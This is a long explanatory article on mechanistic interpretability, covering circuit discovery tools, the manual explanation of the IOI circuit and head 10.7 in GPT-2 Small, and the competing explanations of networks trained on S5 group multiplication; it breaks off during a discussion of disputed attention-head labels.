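# Standardising the explanation of circuits in mechanistic interpretability, and why it still takes so much manual work

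## What is the explanatory step, and what comes before it?

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Developers design a language model's training, but training sets the millions or billions of numbers inside the model, and nobody writes down the procedure those numbers carry out. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares the field's task to recovering readable source code from a compiled program.

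Researchers usually study one behaviour at a time. A much-studied example is completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", a task called indirect object identification, or IOI. Researchers first find the parts of the network that matter for the behaviour, which is called localisation. In the explanatory step, they then say what each part does and how the parts together perform the task. Software now handles much of the localisation, but people still do most of the explaining. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) describes that work as "labor-intensive and difficult to standardize".

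### The parts of a transformer

Most of this research concerns transformers, the network design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each position in the text has one running vector, called the residual stream, and each layer adds something to it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a fixed matrix, the unembedding matrix, to get one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable it is as the next token.

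Attention heads and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers add information to the residual stream. An attention head moves information between positions. For each position, it computes weights for that position and the earlier ones, then adds a mixture of their information in those proportions. An MLP layer transforms the information at each position separately. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the literature, has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers, and 12 MLP layers.

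If one leaves out some normalisation steps, the arithmetic of a layer is simple:

residual stream after the layer = residual stream before it + attention output + MLP output

The final residual stream therefore equals the original token vector plus everything that the heads and MLP layers have added. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats this additivity as central to mechanistic work because it lets an analyst study one head's contribution alone. Additivity also explains why a head in an early layer can directly influence a head many layers later.

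A component is a part of a transformer that the analyst treats as one unit, usually an attention head or an MLP layer. A circuit is the set of components, and the connections between them, said to produce a given behaviour. Researchers often call the components nodes and the connections edges. A feature is a direction or unit inside the network that responds to a recognisable property of the input or output. For example, the token "dog" may activate features for "animal" and "pet". Some recent circuits use these finer-grained features as nodes instead of whole heads and layers.

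The best-known small circuit consists of two attention heads. Given the text "Mr Dursley was thin and bold. Mr D", a model can use it to continue with "urs", the token that followed "D" the first time. One head, the previous-token head, adds to each position information about the token just before it, so the position of "urs" contains information about "D". When "D" appears again, a later head, the induction head, uses that information to find "urs" and raise its logit. This account of what each head does explains the circuit, while describing it only as two heads connected by an edge is correct but explains almost nothing.

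### Tools for finding out what a component does

The quickest thing to check is a head's attention pattern, the table of weights it assigned to each earlier position on a given prompt. If a head at the end of the IOI sentence puts most of its weight on "Mary", an analyst can make a first guess about what the head does. This is only a guess, because the weights show where the head got information but not what it did with it.

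The logit lens works from the output side. The analyst takes a vector from the middle of the network and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, as though it were the final vector, to get a ranking of vocabulary tokens. If the top tokens are "pancakes", "coffee" and "bread", the vector probably encodes something about breakfast. Rai and colleagues caution that such evidence is correlational. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the method captures only a component's direct effect on the output and misses its effects through later layers.

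Analysts get causal evidence by intervening on the model. In activation patching, they replace a component's output with its output on another input and see what changes. For example, an analyst runs the model on "The capital city of France is" and "The capital city of Italy is", then runs the French prompt again with one component's output swapped for the one from the Italian run. If "Paris" loses probability to "Rome", that component carries information that separates the two prompts. The analyst can also patch from the French run into the Italian one, to see how far a single component restores "Paris". Sharkey and colleagues note that the experiment picks up only what differs between the prompts, which limits its use for explanation. Both answers are cities, so a component that makes the answer a city may show no effect.

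Ablation removes a component's contribution, for example by setting its output to zero or to its average over many prompts. If a component's usual outputs lie around a circle, their average is at the centre, a value the rest of the network has never received, so the resulting damage may have little to do with the component's function. Many researchers therefore prefer to patch in the component's output from another real prompt.

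### From a behaviour to an explanation

A circuit study has four stages: choosing a behaviour and a set of prompts, locating the circuit, explaining its components, and validating the explanation. Published workflows divide these stages differently. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker et al., 2023) presented the first influential workflow, which has three steps common to several earlier manual studies. Researchers first choose a behaviour, a dataset that elicits it and a metric for it. They then decide how finely to divide the network, for instance into heads and MLP layers or into single neurons. Finally, they patch repeatedly to remove every component and connection that the behaviour doesn't need. One short subsection covers explaining what remains, for which the researcher "can formulate and test hypotheses" about each node.

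Two years later, Sharkey and colleagues set out five steps, with explanation as the fourth. The first three are defining the task, decomposing the network and identifying the relevant subgraph. The fourth is a loop of description and validation, in which researchers propose a function for a component, design an experiment to test the proposal, and revise it. Sharkey and colleagues call this step "less formulaic" than the ones before it and say that it relies on intuition. The fifth step is a final check of the whole circuit.

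Decisions in the early stages limit what the explanation can be about. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, give an example from IOI. If the contrasting prompt replaces a name with a random one, the experiment isolates how the model picks the right name over a random name, rather than how it picks the indirect object over the subject. These are different tasks and may involve different components. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) observes that standard methods average each edge's score over all prompts and return one circuit, which assumes, without a test, that the model handles every prompt by the same mechanism. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that a circuit can match the model well on average over a dataset but poorly on individual prompts. An analyst who explains the averaged circuit may therefore be describing a blend of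 mechanisms.

### What the software returns

Conmy and colleagues automated the repeated patching with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which starts at the model's output and works back towards the input. At each node, it goes through the incoming edges one at a time, replacing the value passed along each edge with the value from a contrasting prompt. It then measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the intact model. If replacing the value increases this difference by less than a threshold set by the user, the algorithm permanently deletes the edge, and the edges left at the end form the circuit.

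ACDC runs the model separately for each edge it tests, which takes a lot of compute in large networks. Attribution patching avoids this by estimating the effect of a patch instead of performing it. For each edge, it multiplies the difference between the two prompts' activations by the gradient of the metric, which measures how sensitive the metric is to a small change at that point. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score all the edges. The estimate is a linear approximation, so it can be wrong where the network responds nonlinearly or where several edges matter only in combination. A third family of methods uses gradient descent to learn which edges can be removed without losing the behaviour.

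With several methods in competition, researchers needed a way to rank them. MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark of Mueller and colleagues, supplies fixed prompts, fixed contrasting prompts and a common measure of faithfulness, which is how closely a circuit reproduces what the full network does:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full model) − m(empty))

Here m is the gap between the logits of the original prompt's correct answer and the contrasting prompt's correct answer, and "empty" is the model with every component ablated. A faithfulness of 0 means the circuit recovers none of the behaviour, and 1 means it shows the same preference for the right answer as the full model. Because larger circuits tend to score better, MIB computes faithfulness at a range of sizes, from 0.1% of the network upwards, and summarises the curve in two numbers. The area under the curve is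 higher for methods that find components which help performance. The area between the curve and 1, where lower is better, is smaller for methods whose circuits behave like the model, including its faults.

By this standard, localisation works well on the familiar tasks. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report the results of an open competition on MIB. For IOI in GPT-2 Small, a random baseline scored 0.75 on the second measure and three of the submitted methods scored 0.02. On a harder set of school science questions, with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the best listed method scored 0.18, compared with 0.74 for the random baseline. High faithfulness is also less common outside such benchmarks. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of behavioural variance.

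A submission to that competition is a file that gives every node and edge either a yes-or-no mark or an importance score. The file has no field for what a component does, and the faithfulness formula has no term for it. The two other standard checks on a circuit don't cover it either. Minimality tests whether the circuit contains anything unnecessary, and completeness tests whether it leaves out anything important. All three checks test which components belong to the circuit, so a circuit could pass them with a wrong explanation or none.

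The Greater-Than task, which Conmy and colleagues use as their running example, shows the gap. Given "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", GPT-2 Small continues with a two-digit number above 17. The network has about 32,000 edges at the level of detail they chose, and ACDC returned 68 of them, all of which an earlier manual study by Hanna, Liu and Variengien had also found. Each edge identifies a sending component and a receiving one, while the manual study explains what the components do. Early components respond to the token "17", attention heads among them pick out the value of the year, and late MLP layers raise the logits of the years that come after it. ACDC did rediscover all five types of component in the circuit, as Conmy and colleagues report, but the types came from the manual work.

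To understand the model, a reader needs an explanation of the circuit. *ADAG* (2026), which describes an automatic system for interpreting circuits, lists the questions that remain once a circuit has been located: what role each node plays, whether the steps form an algorithm a person can follow, and whether the circuit supports any generalisation to other outputs. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes this explanatory stage as less explored than the discovery of components.

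### Slow to write, hard to compare

A program can score every edge in a network with three passes through it, but the second product still takes a long time to make. According to Haklay and colleagues, this is because analysts must look for patterns across large volumes of experimental results, form hypotheses and write special prompts to test them. Published analyses have typically taken several researchers a substantial amount of time. The IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small has 26 attention heads, which its discoverers sorted into seven classes, according to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026). Each class needed its own hypothesis and evidence.

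Two such accounts are also hard to compare. Lists of edges over the same network can be compared by counting the edges they share, but prose accounts may differ in wording, level of abstraction or framing and still both be valid, as Haklay and colleagues observe. They may also describe different units, since one team explains heads and another explains features, and Barez and colleagues complain that the field's methods come with incompatible metrics. A reader cannot easily settle a disagreement by going back to the reasoning, because, as Sharkey and colleagues note, papers usually present only the final description and leave out the rounds of guessing and testing that led to it.

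## How is a component explained by hand, and where does the time go?

The IOI study is a useful example of the manual work because its team described some of its mistakes as well as its results. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to explain how GPT-2 Small chooses "Mary" over "John" at the end of the IOI sentence. They wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these prompts, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The gap between the two logits, called the logit difference, averaged 3.56, and the team measured it in most of its experiments.

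### The circuit and its algorithm

A person could do the task in three steps: find the names in the sentence, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the remaining name. Wang and colleagues argue that the circuit's 26 attention heads carry out this procedure, and the table lists their seven classes. Head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, with both counted from zero.

| Class | Heads | What they do in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" |
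|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went" |
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and signal that the name is a repeat |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Produce the same signal by another route, using what the previous token heads wrote at "went" |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal to the final word and steer the name movers away from "John" (S stands for subject) |
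| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" from the final word and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup name mover heads | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Contribute little normally, but take over if the name movers are missing |

Apart from the backup heads, the table runs roughly from input to output, but the team worked backwards. It first looked for heads that affect the logits directly, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on towards the input. At each stage it had to locate the heads and then work out what they were doing.

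### Explaining one name mover head

Wang and colleagues found head 9.9 by path patching, a narrower form of activation patching that changes only what one component passes to one chosen destination. They ran the model on an IOI sentence but replaced one head's direct contribution to the logits with its contribution on a matching sentence with three unrelated names. If the head carries information that separates Mary from John, the logit difference should fall. It fell sharply for 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0, while patching most other heads had little effect.

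The attention patterns gave a first idea of what these heads do. From the final word, the three name movers put an average weight of 0.59 on "Mary". The team then used a variant of the logit lens to measure how far a head's output points towards each of the two names. Across 500 samples, the more a head attended to a name, the more it raised that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81.

These results suggested that the head attends to the correct name and copies whatever it attends to. The claim about copying is general, so the team tested it apart from the head's usual attention. They took the model's vector at each name early in the network and computed what the head would write if it attended to that name alone. In more than 95% of 1,000 samples, the name was among the five tokens whose logits the head would raise most, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

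The first part of the hypothesis did not explain why the head attends to "Mary" and not "John". To find out, the team patched the paths into the name movers' queries, the vectors that determine which positions a head attends to. Patching the paths from four earlier heads had the largest effect. When the team patched all four at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary", so the team called the four S-inhibition heads.

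These heads could be passing on the repeated name ("avoid John") or its location ("avoid the fourth word"). In ordinary IOI prompts the two signals always agree, so the team built new sets of prompts that pulled them apart. Some kept the word order but used different names, and others swapped the positions of the first two names. The researchers then patched the S-inhibition heads' outputs from each set into the original run. With random names in the original positions, the logit difference fell only from 3.55 to 2.45. With the original repeated name but the positions swapped, it fell to −0.99, so the model now preferred the wrong name. The results for all six combinations roughly fit one formula:

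logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal

Each signal is 1 when it matches the original sentence and −1 when reversed, and the name signal is 0 when the name is random. The position signal therefore matters more than twice as much as the name signal. The team suspected that the position signal encodes the distance between the two occurrences of "John", but had little evidence for this.

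So explaining one head required experiments on four others, and explaining those four led to the duplicate token and induction heads. Wang and colleagues list checks on both of these classes that they wanted to make but left out "due to time constraints".

### How the account of head 10.7 changed

Path patching also revealed two heads with the opposite effect, 10.7 and 11.10. Patching either one raised the logit difference, so these heads normally reduce the model's preference for the right answer. They attend to names as the name movers do, but lower the logits of those names. Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers and speculated that they hedge the model's predictions so that its loss is lower when it is wrong.

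A year later, in *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied head 10.7 on OpenWebText, an open replication of GPT-2's training data. They found that the head has one main job across ordinary text, and that this job is not specific to names. In the phrase "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier parts of the model predict "love" as the next word because it has just appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression.

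They supported the new account with evidence from the head's behaviour and its weights. They sampled completions where the head helped the model most, and 80% of the sample met their criteria for copy suppression. In the weights, they found that for 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose logits it lowers most. A similar test of the attention weights showed that, for 95.7% of tokens, predicting the token makes the head attend most strongly to an earlier copy of it.

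To measure how much of the head's behaviour this account covers, they removed everything the head does except copy suppression. At each position, the head could respond only to the earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, the top 5%, and could only lower the logits of those tokens. They compared the model's output probabilities after this edit with the probabilities after ablating the head's whole direct effect:

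effect explained = 1 − (change in output with only copy suppression left) / (change in output with the head's direct effect ablated)

The explanation accounted for 76.9% of the head's direct effect, and for 88.1% in the 1% of cases where ablating the head changed the output most. McDougall and colleagues believed this was the most comprehensive description of a language model component at the time, but it doesn't predict exactly when or how strongly the head will act.

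The IOI result is now a special case of copy suppression. The name movers predict "Mary", which appears earlier in the sentence, so head 10.7 suppresses it. The older label correctly described what the head does on IOI prompts, but it was limited to names because of the prompts. Other researchers had described "anti-induction" heads, which lower the logit of the token that an induction head would raise. Of all the heads in GPT-2 Small, 10.7 scored highest on both anti-induction and copy suppression, so researchers had given two labels to what seems to be one behaviour.

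### Where the work goes

Much of the work goes into choosing contrasting prompts, and mistakes there are easy to miss. A companion post by the IOI team, *Some Lessons Learned from Studying Indirect Object*, describes an early version of the team's ablations, which replaced a head's output with its average over IOI sentences. Ablating the duplicate token and induction heads this way had little effect, which made them look unimportant. But every IOI sentence repeats a name, so the average still indicated that a name had been repeated, though not which one. The team had to switch to averages over sentences with three different names. It also computed these averages separately for each template, because a given position may hold a verb in one template and a conjunction in another.

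An analyst also has to decide how general a role description should be. "Copies Mary", "copies names" and "copies whatever it attends to" all fit the first results for head 9.9, and each needs different evidence. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) found that many of the heads that copy names in IOI in the larger GPT-2 Medium also copy colour words in another task, and they call them simply mover heads. The level of detail matters too. Wang and colleagues explained only the attention heads and not the MLP layers, although the model can't do the task when all the MLP layers after the first are ablated. McDougall and colleagues explained one head at the level of its weights, which took a full paper.

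Many attention heads have several roles, so a description of just one is incomplete. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) studied every head in GPT-2 Small and estimated that at least 90% have multiple unrelated roles. Even a well-known type of head can serve an unexpected purpose. Induction heads usually help a model to continue a repeated sequence, but in the IOI circuit, later heads use their output to locate the repeated name. An analyst who only recognised the attention pattern would have missed this.

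Backup heads complicate ablation. Wang and colleagues expected the circuit to fail when they ablated all three name movers at once, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over. From that experiment alone, the name movers would seem almost irrelevant. The team then had to repeat its path patching on the ablated model to find the replacements, and kept the eight with the largest effects. Four behave much like name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and the other two have their own patterns.

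Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation between layers in models trained without dropout. McDougall and colleagues traced part of the effect in IOI to copy suppression. Once the name movers stop predicting "Mary", the negative heads have less to suppress, which partly makes up for the loss. By their measure, the two negative heads account for 39% of the compensation. The backup heads work differently, and McDougall and colleagues could only partly explain their behaviour.

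As McDougall and colleagues point out, a search that keeps only components that help the model will miss heads that work against the answer. The resulting explanation will be wrong about how the model reaches its output. Similar components appear in much larger models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) often found late features in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that become active just before a likely word and lower its probability. They suspect these features regulate the model's confidence, but are unsure of their exact role.

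Then the analyst must check whether the explanation holds beyond the prompts that suggested it. *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI* tested GPT-2 Small on all 9 million sentences that one family of the original templates can produce. The model failed for a noticeable share of the names, including Lisa, and the high average had hidden this. The IOI team writes in its companion post that the logit difference varies by about 40% between prompts, and that it has no good explanation for the variation. The model probably uses slightly different circuits for different templates. The team always averaged over all templates, so the published circuit may be only the one that was most active overall.

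New prompts can also show that an explanation has some predictive value. If the circuit finds the answer by discarding repeated names, repeating "Mary" too should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, and the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of "John" had no such effect. But the S-inhibition heads now attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", and the published explanation doesn't cover this change.

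### What carries over to the next task

If every task used its own set of components, each new explanation would have to start from scratch. To test whether tasks share components, Merullo and colleagues used a task called Colored Objects. The prompt lists three objects and their colours, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one. GPT-2 Small does this badly, so they used GPT-2 Medium and first had to repeat the IOI analysis on that model.

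Of the 32 heads that belonged to at least one of the two circuits, 25 (78%) belonged to both. In each task, early heads detect a repeated word and late heads copy the answer, but the middle step differs. In IOI, the S-inhibition heads signal which name the mover heads should avoid, while in Colored Objects, three "content gatherer" heads signal which object the question is about. Merullo and colleagues tested this role by blocking these heads' attention from the final position to the relevant words in the question. Accuracy fell from about 50% to 35%, close to a random choice among the three colours, while the same intervention on randomly chosen heads made no difference.

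The IOI account also helped explain why GPT-2 Medium got only 49.6% of the Colored Objects prompts right. Its inhibition heads were active, but they spread their attention over all the colours, including the correct one. The researchers forced these heads and one negative head to attend to the two wrong colours, as the IOI account suggested they should, and accuracy rose to 93.7%. The mover heads then attended less to the wrong colours, as the IOI circuit would predict.

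But a known role is only a starting hypothesis for the next task or model. The inhibition heads had the same weights in both tasks, yet they helped in one and slightly hurt in the other. Unlike the negative heads in GPT-2 Small, the one in GPT-2 Medium attends only to the second "John" and lowers its logit, which helps the model find the right answer. The 78% overlap also depends on the cutoff for including a head. Merullo and colleagues counted the top 2% of heads at each stage, and say they have no exact way to measure overlap. They chose the two tasks because both seemed to require copying an item from a list, and they note that the Greater-Than circuit shares essentially no heads or behaviours with IOI in GPT-2 Small.

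Reuse isn't guaranteed even when only the wording changes. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Nainani and colleagues, which found that the model reused the IOI circuit on variants of the prompt but with additional input connections. It concludes that researchers should presume neither reuse nor failure in a new setting. An analyst can save time on forming hypotheses but still has to run the experiments.

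### How long it takes

The most specific figures come from Anthropic and concern attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features influenced one another and the output on a single prompt. According to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), it takes "a few hours of human effort" to understand the circuits, even for prompts of only tens of words. Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained analyst can often spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one to two hours, but follow-up experiments can take longer.

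Much of this time goes into reading about features and grouping them. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) reports that a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, even after software has removed the less important ones. The analyst reads examples of text that activate each feature, labels the feature, and combines related features into supernodes, which are groups treated as one concept.

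Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, also say that fully annotating a graph takes one to two researcher-hours, but they cite Lindsey and colleagues for the figure, so it isn't independent evidence. Lindsey and colleagues, who were experienced users of their own tool, estimated the figure without timing a group of analysts. It applies to cases where the method works, and they report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If the failures took as long as the successes, each satisfying explanation would take four to eight researcher-hours, excluding validation and training the feature model.

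There is less information about how much work it takes to explain circuits made of heads and MLP layers. Wang and colleagues, a team of five, don't say how many hours the IOI study took, but they mention in a companion post that one author spent an hour thinking about prompts that might fool the model before finding the repeated-name trick. The paper on head 10.7 also had five authors. Lindsey and colleagues say that reading an attribution graph takes "drastically less" time than starting a research project from scratch, but don't say how much less.

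The agent that Haklay and colleagues built to explain circuit components gives a rough idea of how many experiments are involved. It made an average of 14.2 tool calls per component, over 4.5 rounds of forming and testing hypotheses. At that rate, a circuit of 26 heads would need about 370 calls. A person might need fewer experiments, or might run many more to rule out alternatives, so the agent's count can't be converted into hours of manual work.

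### Were the tasks chosen because they were easy?

The known figures for manual effort may also be low because of the tasks researchers choose. The IOI team calls its approach "streetlight interpretability", meaning that researchers study behaviours they can already see clearly and expect to be able to explain. The team picked IOI largely because it has a crisp algorithm whose discrete steps are likely to correspond to discrete components. In a companion post, the team says the task is probably unrepresentative of how easy interpretability is in general.

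The same considerations still guide the choice of task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses IOI because the answer is a single token and easy to score, the templates vary in controlled ways, and the results can be compared with existing literature. The last reason favours tasks that others have already explained. Lindsey and colleagues, who study a wider range of behaviours in a commercial model, describe their published cases as a biased sample shaped by the limits of their tools.

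Wang and colleagues defend the narrow focus by comparing IOI to a model organism in biology, a species that researchers study closely to learn about others. Backup heads and copy suppression support the comparison, since researchers have found similar effects in other models. But even if the findings generalise, explaining a harder behaviour could take much more work. Wang and colleagues suspect that most language model behaviours consist of many weak correlations spread across many components. They met one such case within IOI itself when they tried to find out why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", a question they leave open in the published explanation.

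## Do two analysts of the same network reach the same explanation?

In 2023, two teams published different explanations of networks that had the same design and were trained on the same task. Agreement should be most likely here, because the networks were small and mathematicians already understood the task. A third team later found that both explanations were partly right.

### How do small networks combine permutations?

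The network receives two permutations, which are reorderings of a set of objects, and must output their product, the single permutation that has the same effect as doing one after the other. With four objects, for example, putting them in the order 3, 2, 1, 4 and then reversing the row gives 4, 1, 2, 3. Five objects have 120 permutations, and combining any two always gives one of the same 120. Mathematicians call this collection the group S5 and refer to combining two of its members as multiplication.

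*Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) describes the usual training setup, in which researchers train the network on a random 40% of the 14,400 possible pairs and test it on the other 8,640. The test pairs are all new combinations of familiar permutations, so the network has to learn the rule to do well.

These networks are much simpler than transformers. They have a single hidden layer, typically of 128 neurons, and here the analyst explains neurons instead of attention heads. Each neuron has one number for every possible first permutation and another for every possible second permutation. It adds the two that apply and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative, an operation called ReLU. The logit for a candidate answer is a weighted sum of these outputs:

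logit of answer z = bias(z) + sum over neurons of [output weight(z) × ReLU(left number(x) + right number(y))]

An explanation has to say why the numbers take the values they do, and why the sum is largest for the right answer.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained the networks with representation theory, which describes groups by means of matrices. A representation assigns a matrix to every permutation in such a way that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. The simplest useful one for S5 assigns 1 to permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest, and is called the sign representation. Another, the standard representation, uses 4×4 matrices. According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network follows three steps:

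1. It converts the inputs a and b into their matrices.
2. It multiplies these to get the matrix of the product, ab.
3. For each candidate answer c, it multiplies that matrix by the matrix of c's inverse and uses the trace of the result, the sum of its diagonal entries, as the logit.

If c is the right answer, step 3 produces the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace.

The team's evidence came mainly from one network. The traces for the sign and standard representations accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and nearly all the variation in the input weights lay in directions belonging to these two representations. The team could also recover the matrices of the products almost exactly from the hidden neurons. Removing the directions that carry the standard matrix of ab raised the network's loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing. The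 team then found the same pattern in networks trained on seven groups.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained 128 networks on S5 and described the neurons quite differently. They found that a neuron's values depend only on which coset a permutation belongs to. A coset is a set of permutations that share a property, such as moving the object in first place to third place.

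One of their examples shows how a neuron can use cosets to test whether two permutations, applied in turn, move an object from first place to fifth. The first permutation moves the object to place a, and the second moves whatever is in place b to fifth, so the object ends up fifth only if a and b are the same place. The neuron has the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 for the five places, and it subtracts the value for b from the value for a. The result is zero if the object ends up fifth and nonzero if it doesn't.

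The neuron therefore rules out an answer when it is active. Because ReLU turns negative totals into zeros, the network needs more neurons with the signs reversed to catch the cases the first one misses. The 25 combinations of starting place and final place are together enough to identify any permutation of five objects.

Stander and colleagues measured how much each neuron's values vary within cosets compared with how much they vary overall. For the vast majority of neurons, the ratio was below one in a million. When they removed every neuron that did not fit the coset pattern at all, accuracy stayed the same in 126 of the 128 networks. To test the cancelling directly, they reversed the sign of the left numbers alone, which reduced accuracy to 0%. Reversing the signs of both the left and right numbers had no effect, as the account predicts.

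### Why the evidence did not settle the dispute

Stander and colleagues reviewed the earlier evidence and concluded that most of it fits their account too. For example, they proved that the number of cosets a candidate shares with the right answer correlates with the trace that Chughtai and colleagues had measured. A network that only counts shared cosets would therefore produce logits that look like traces. They found no sign that the network stores or multiplies matrices, except for the 1×1 matrices of the sign representation.

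This result is still compatible with the finding that the product matrices can be recovered from the neurons, because an analyst may be able to calculate a quantity from a network's activity even if the network never uses it as a step in its procedure.

The ablations didn't show which account was right either. Chughtai and colleagues removed directions associated with a representation, and Stander and colleagues removed neurons according to how well they fitted the coset pattern. In these networks, the neurons that follow cosets also lie in the directions of a representation, so removing the important parts should ruin performance under either account. The teams also reported different quantities, mostly losses and shares of variance for a single network in Chughtai's case and mostly accuracies across 128 networks in Stander's.

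The test that looked most decisive replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which keeps the information that ReLU discards. The average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. Stander and colleagues had expected an improvement, and they argued that the matrix account does not predict one. But in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated the team's interventions on a network for which the coset account could not be true, and the results went in the same direction. Passing these interventions was therefore only weak evidence for the coset account, although failing them could have been strong evidence against it.

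Stander and colleagues write that finding out why the two interpretations differed took "extensive effort", even though they had discussed the project with Chughtai. The accounts could not simply be translations of each other, because the subgroups of S5 don't match its basic representations one to one. S5 has 156 subgroups, each with its own cosets, but only seven basic representations.

For a simpler task, translation shows that two seemingly different explanations describe the same calculation. Nanda and colleagues had found that networks trained to add numbers modulo 113, as on a clock with 113 hours, use trigonometric identities. Chughtai and colleagues showed that this is their own algorithm, which multiplies representation matrices, applied to a different group. Each number corresponds to a rotation, and adding two numbers corresponds to multiplying two 2×2 rotation matrices. The trace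 of a rotation matrix is twice the cosine of its angle, so it is largest when the angle is zero, which happens at the right answer.

### What the third team found

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5 and found that both earlier observations held in all of them. Each neuron draws on a single representation, and its values are nearly constant within cosets. Neither earlier team had explained how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues did not explain how the ReLU step does the matrix multiplication that their account requires of it. Stander and colleagues did not say which of the many possible sets of cancelling values the network uses, or what the bias does.

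The missing structure is a small set of vectors. The standard representation has five, evenly spaced in four-dimensional space, and multiplying them by a permutation's matrix only rearranges them. Every neuron is built from a pair of these vectors, and a complete set of pairs needs 5 × 5 = 25 neurons.

This vector structure explains both earlier findings. The neuron's values are combinations of entries in the representation's matrices, as Chughtai and colleagues saw. The neuron also has the same value for all permutations that send a given vector to the same destination, and those permutations form a coset. Wu and colleagues proved that one set of a neuron's input numbers has both properties if and only if it has this structure.

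Their account also explains an unexpected result in the first paper. Networks learned S5's second representation with 4×4 matrices much less often than the standard one, although Chughtai and colleagues had expected them to learn the two about equally often. Wu and colleagues found that the second representation's smallest set of vectors has ten members, so a network needs at least 100 neurons to use it, compared with 25 for the standard one.

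Even so, Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of their networks. They checked each explanation by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for the network. With their own explanation, they proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks, while the coset explanation gave no useful minimum for any. They found that many of the networks where their explanation failed depart from the structure they had described, for instance by leaving out some of the pairs.

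A later proof supports parts of this picture. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that training drives each neuron towards a single representation. It also derives a relation between the input and output weights like the one Wu and colleagues observed. The networks in the proof square each neuron's summed input instead of applying ReLU, and they train on the complete multiplication table, so the proof doesn't directly cover the disputed networks.

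*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) opens with this dispute as an example of why the field needs auditing standards. Both original papers passed peer review and looked credible, and readers had no established way to choose between them. The paper that reconciled them came out 20 months after the first. Disputes about real language models would presumably be harder to settle, because in this case the researchers could test every possible input and had a complete mathematical theory of the task.

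### Disputed labels for attention heads

Disagreements about a single head are narrower but can be hard to settle if the head's label is vague. Haklay and colleagues found two cases when they compared their agent's explanations with published ones.

The first concerns head 2.6 in Pythia-160M, a small open language model. Tigges and colleagues had labelled it a previous-token head in their 2024 analysis of the IOI task. The agent's experiments did not consistently show that pattern, so Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 examples from the Pile, a large collection of ordinary text. The head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of them.

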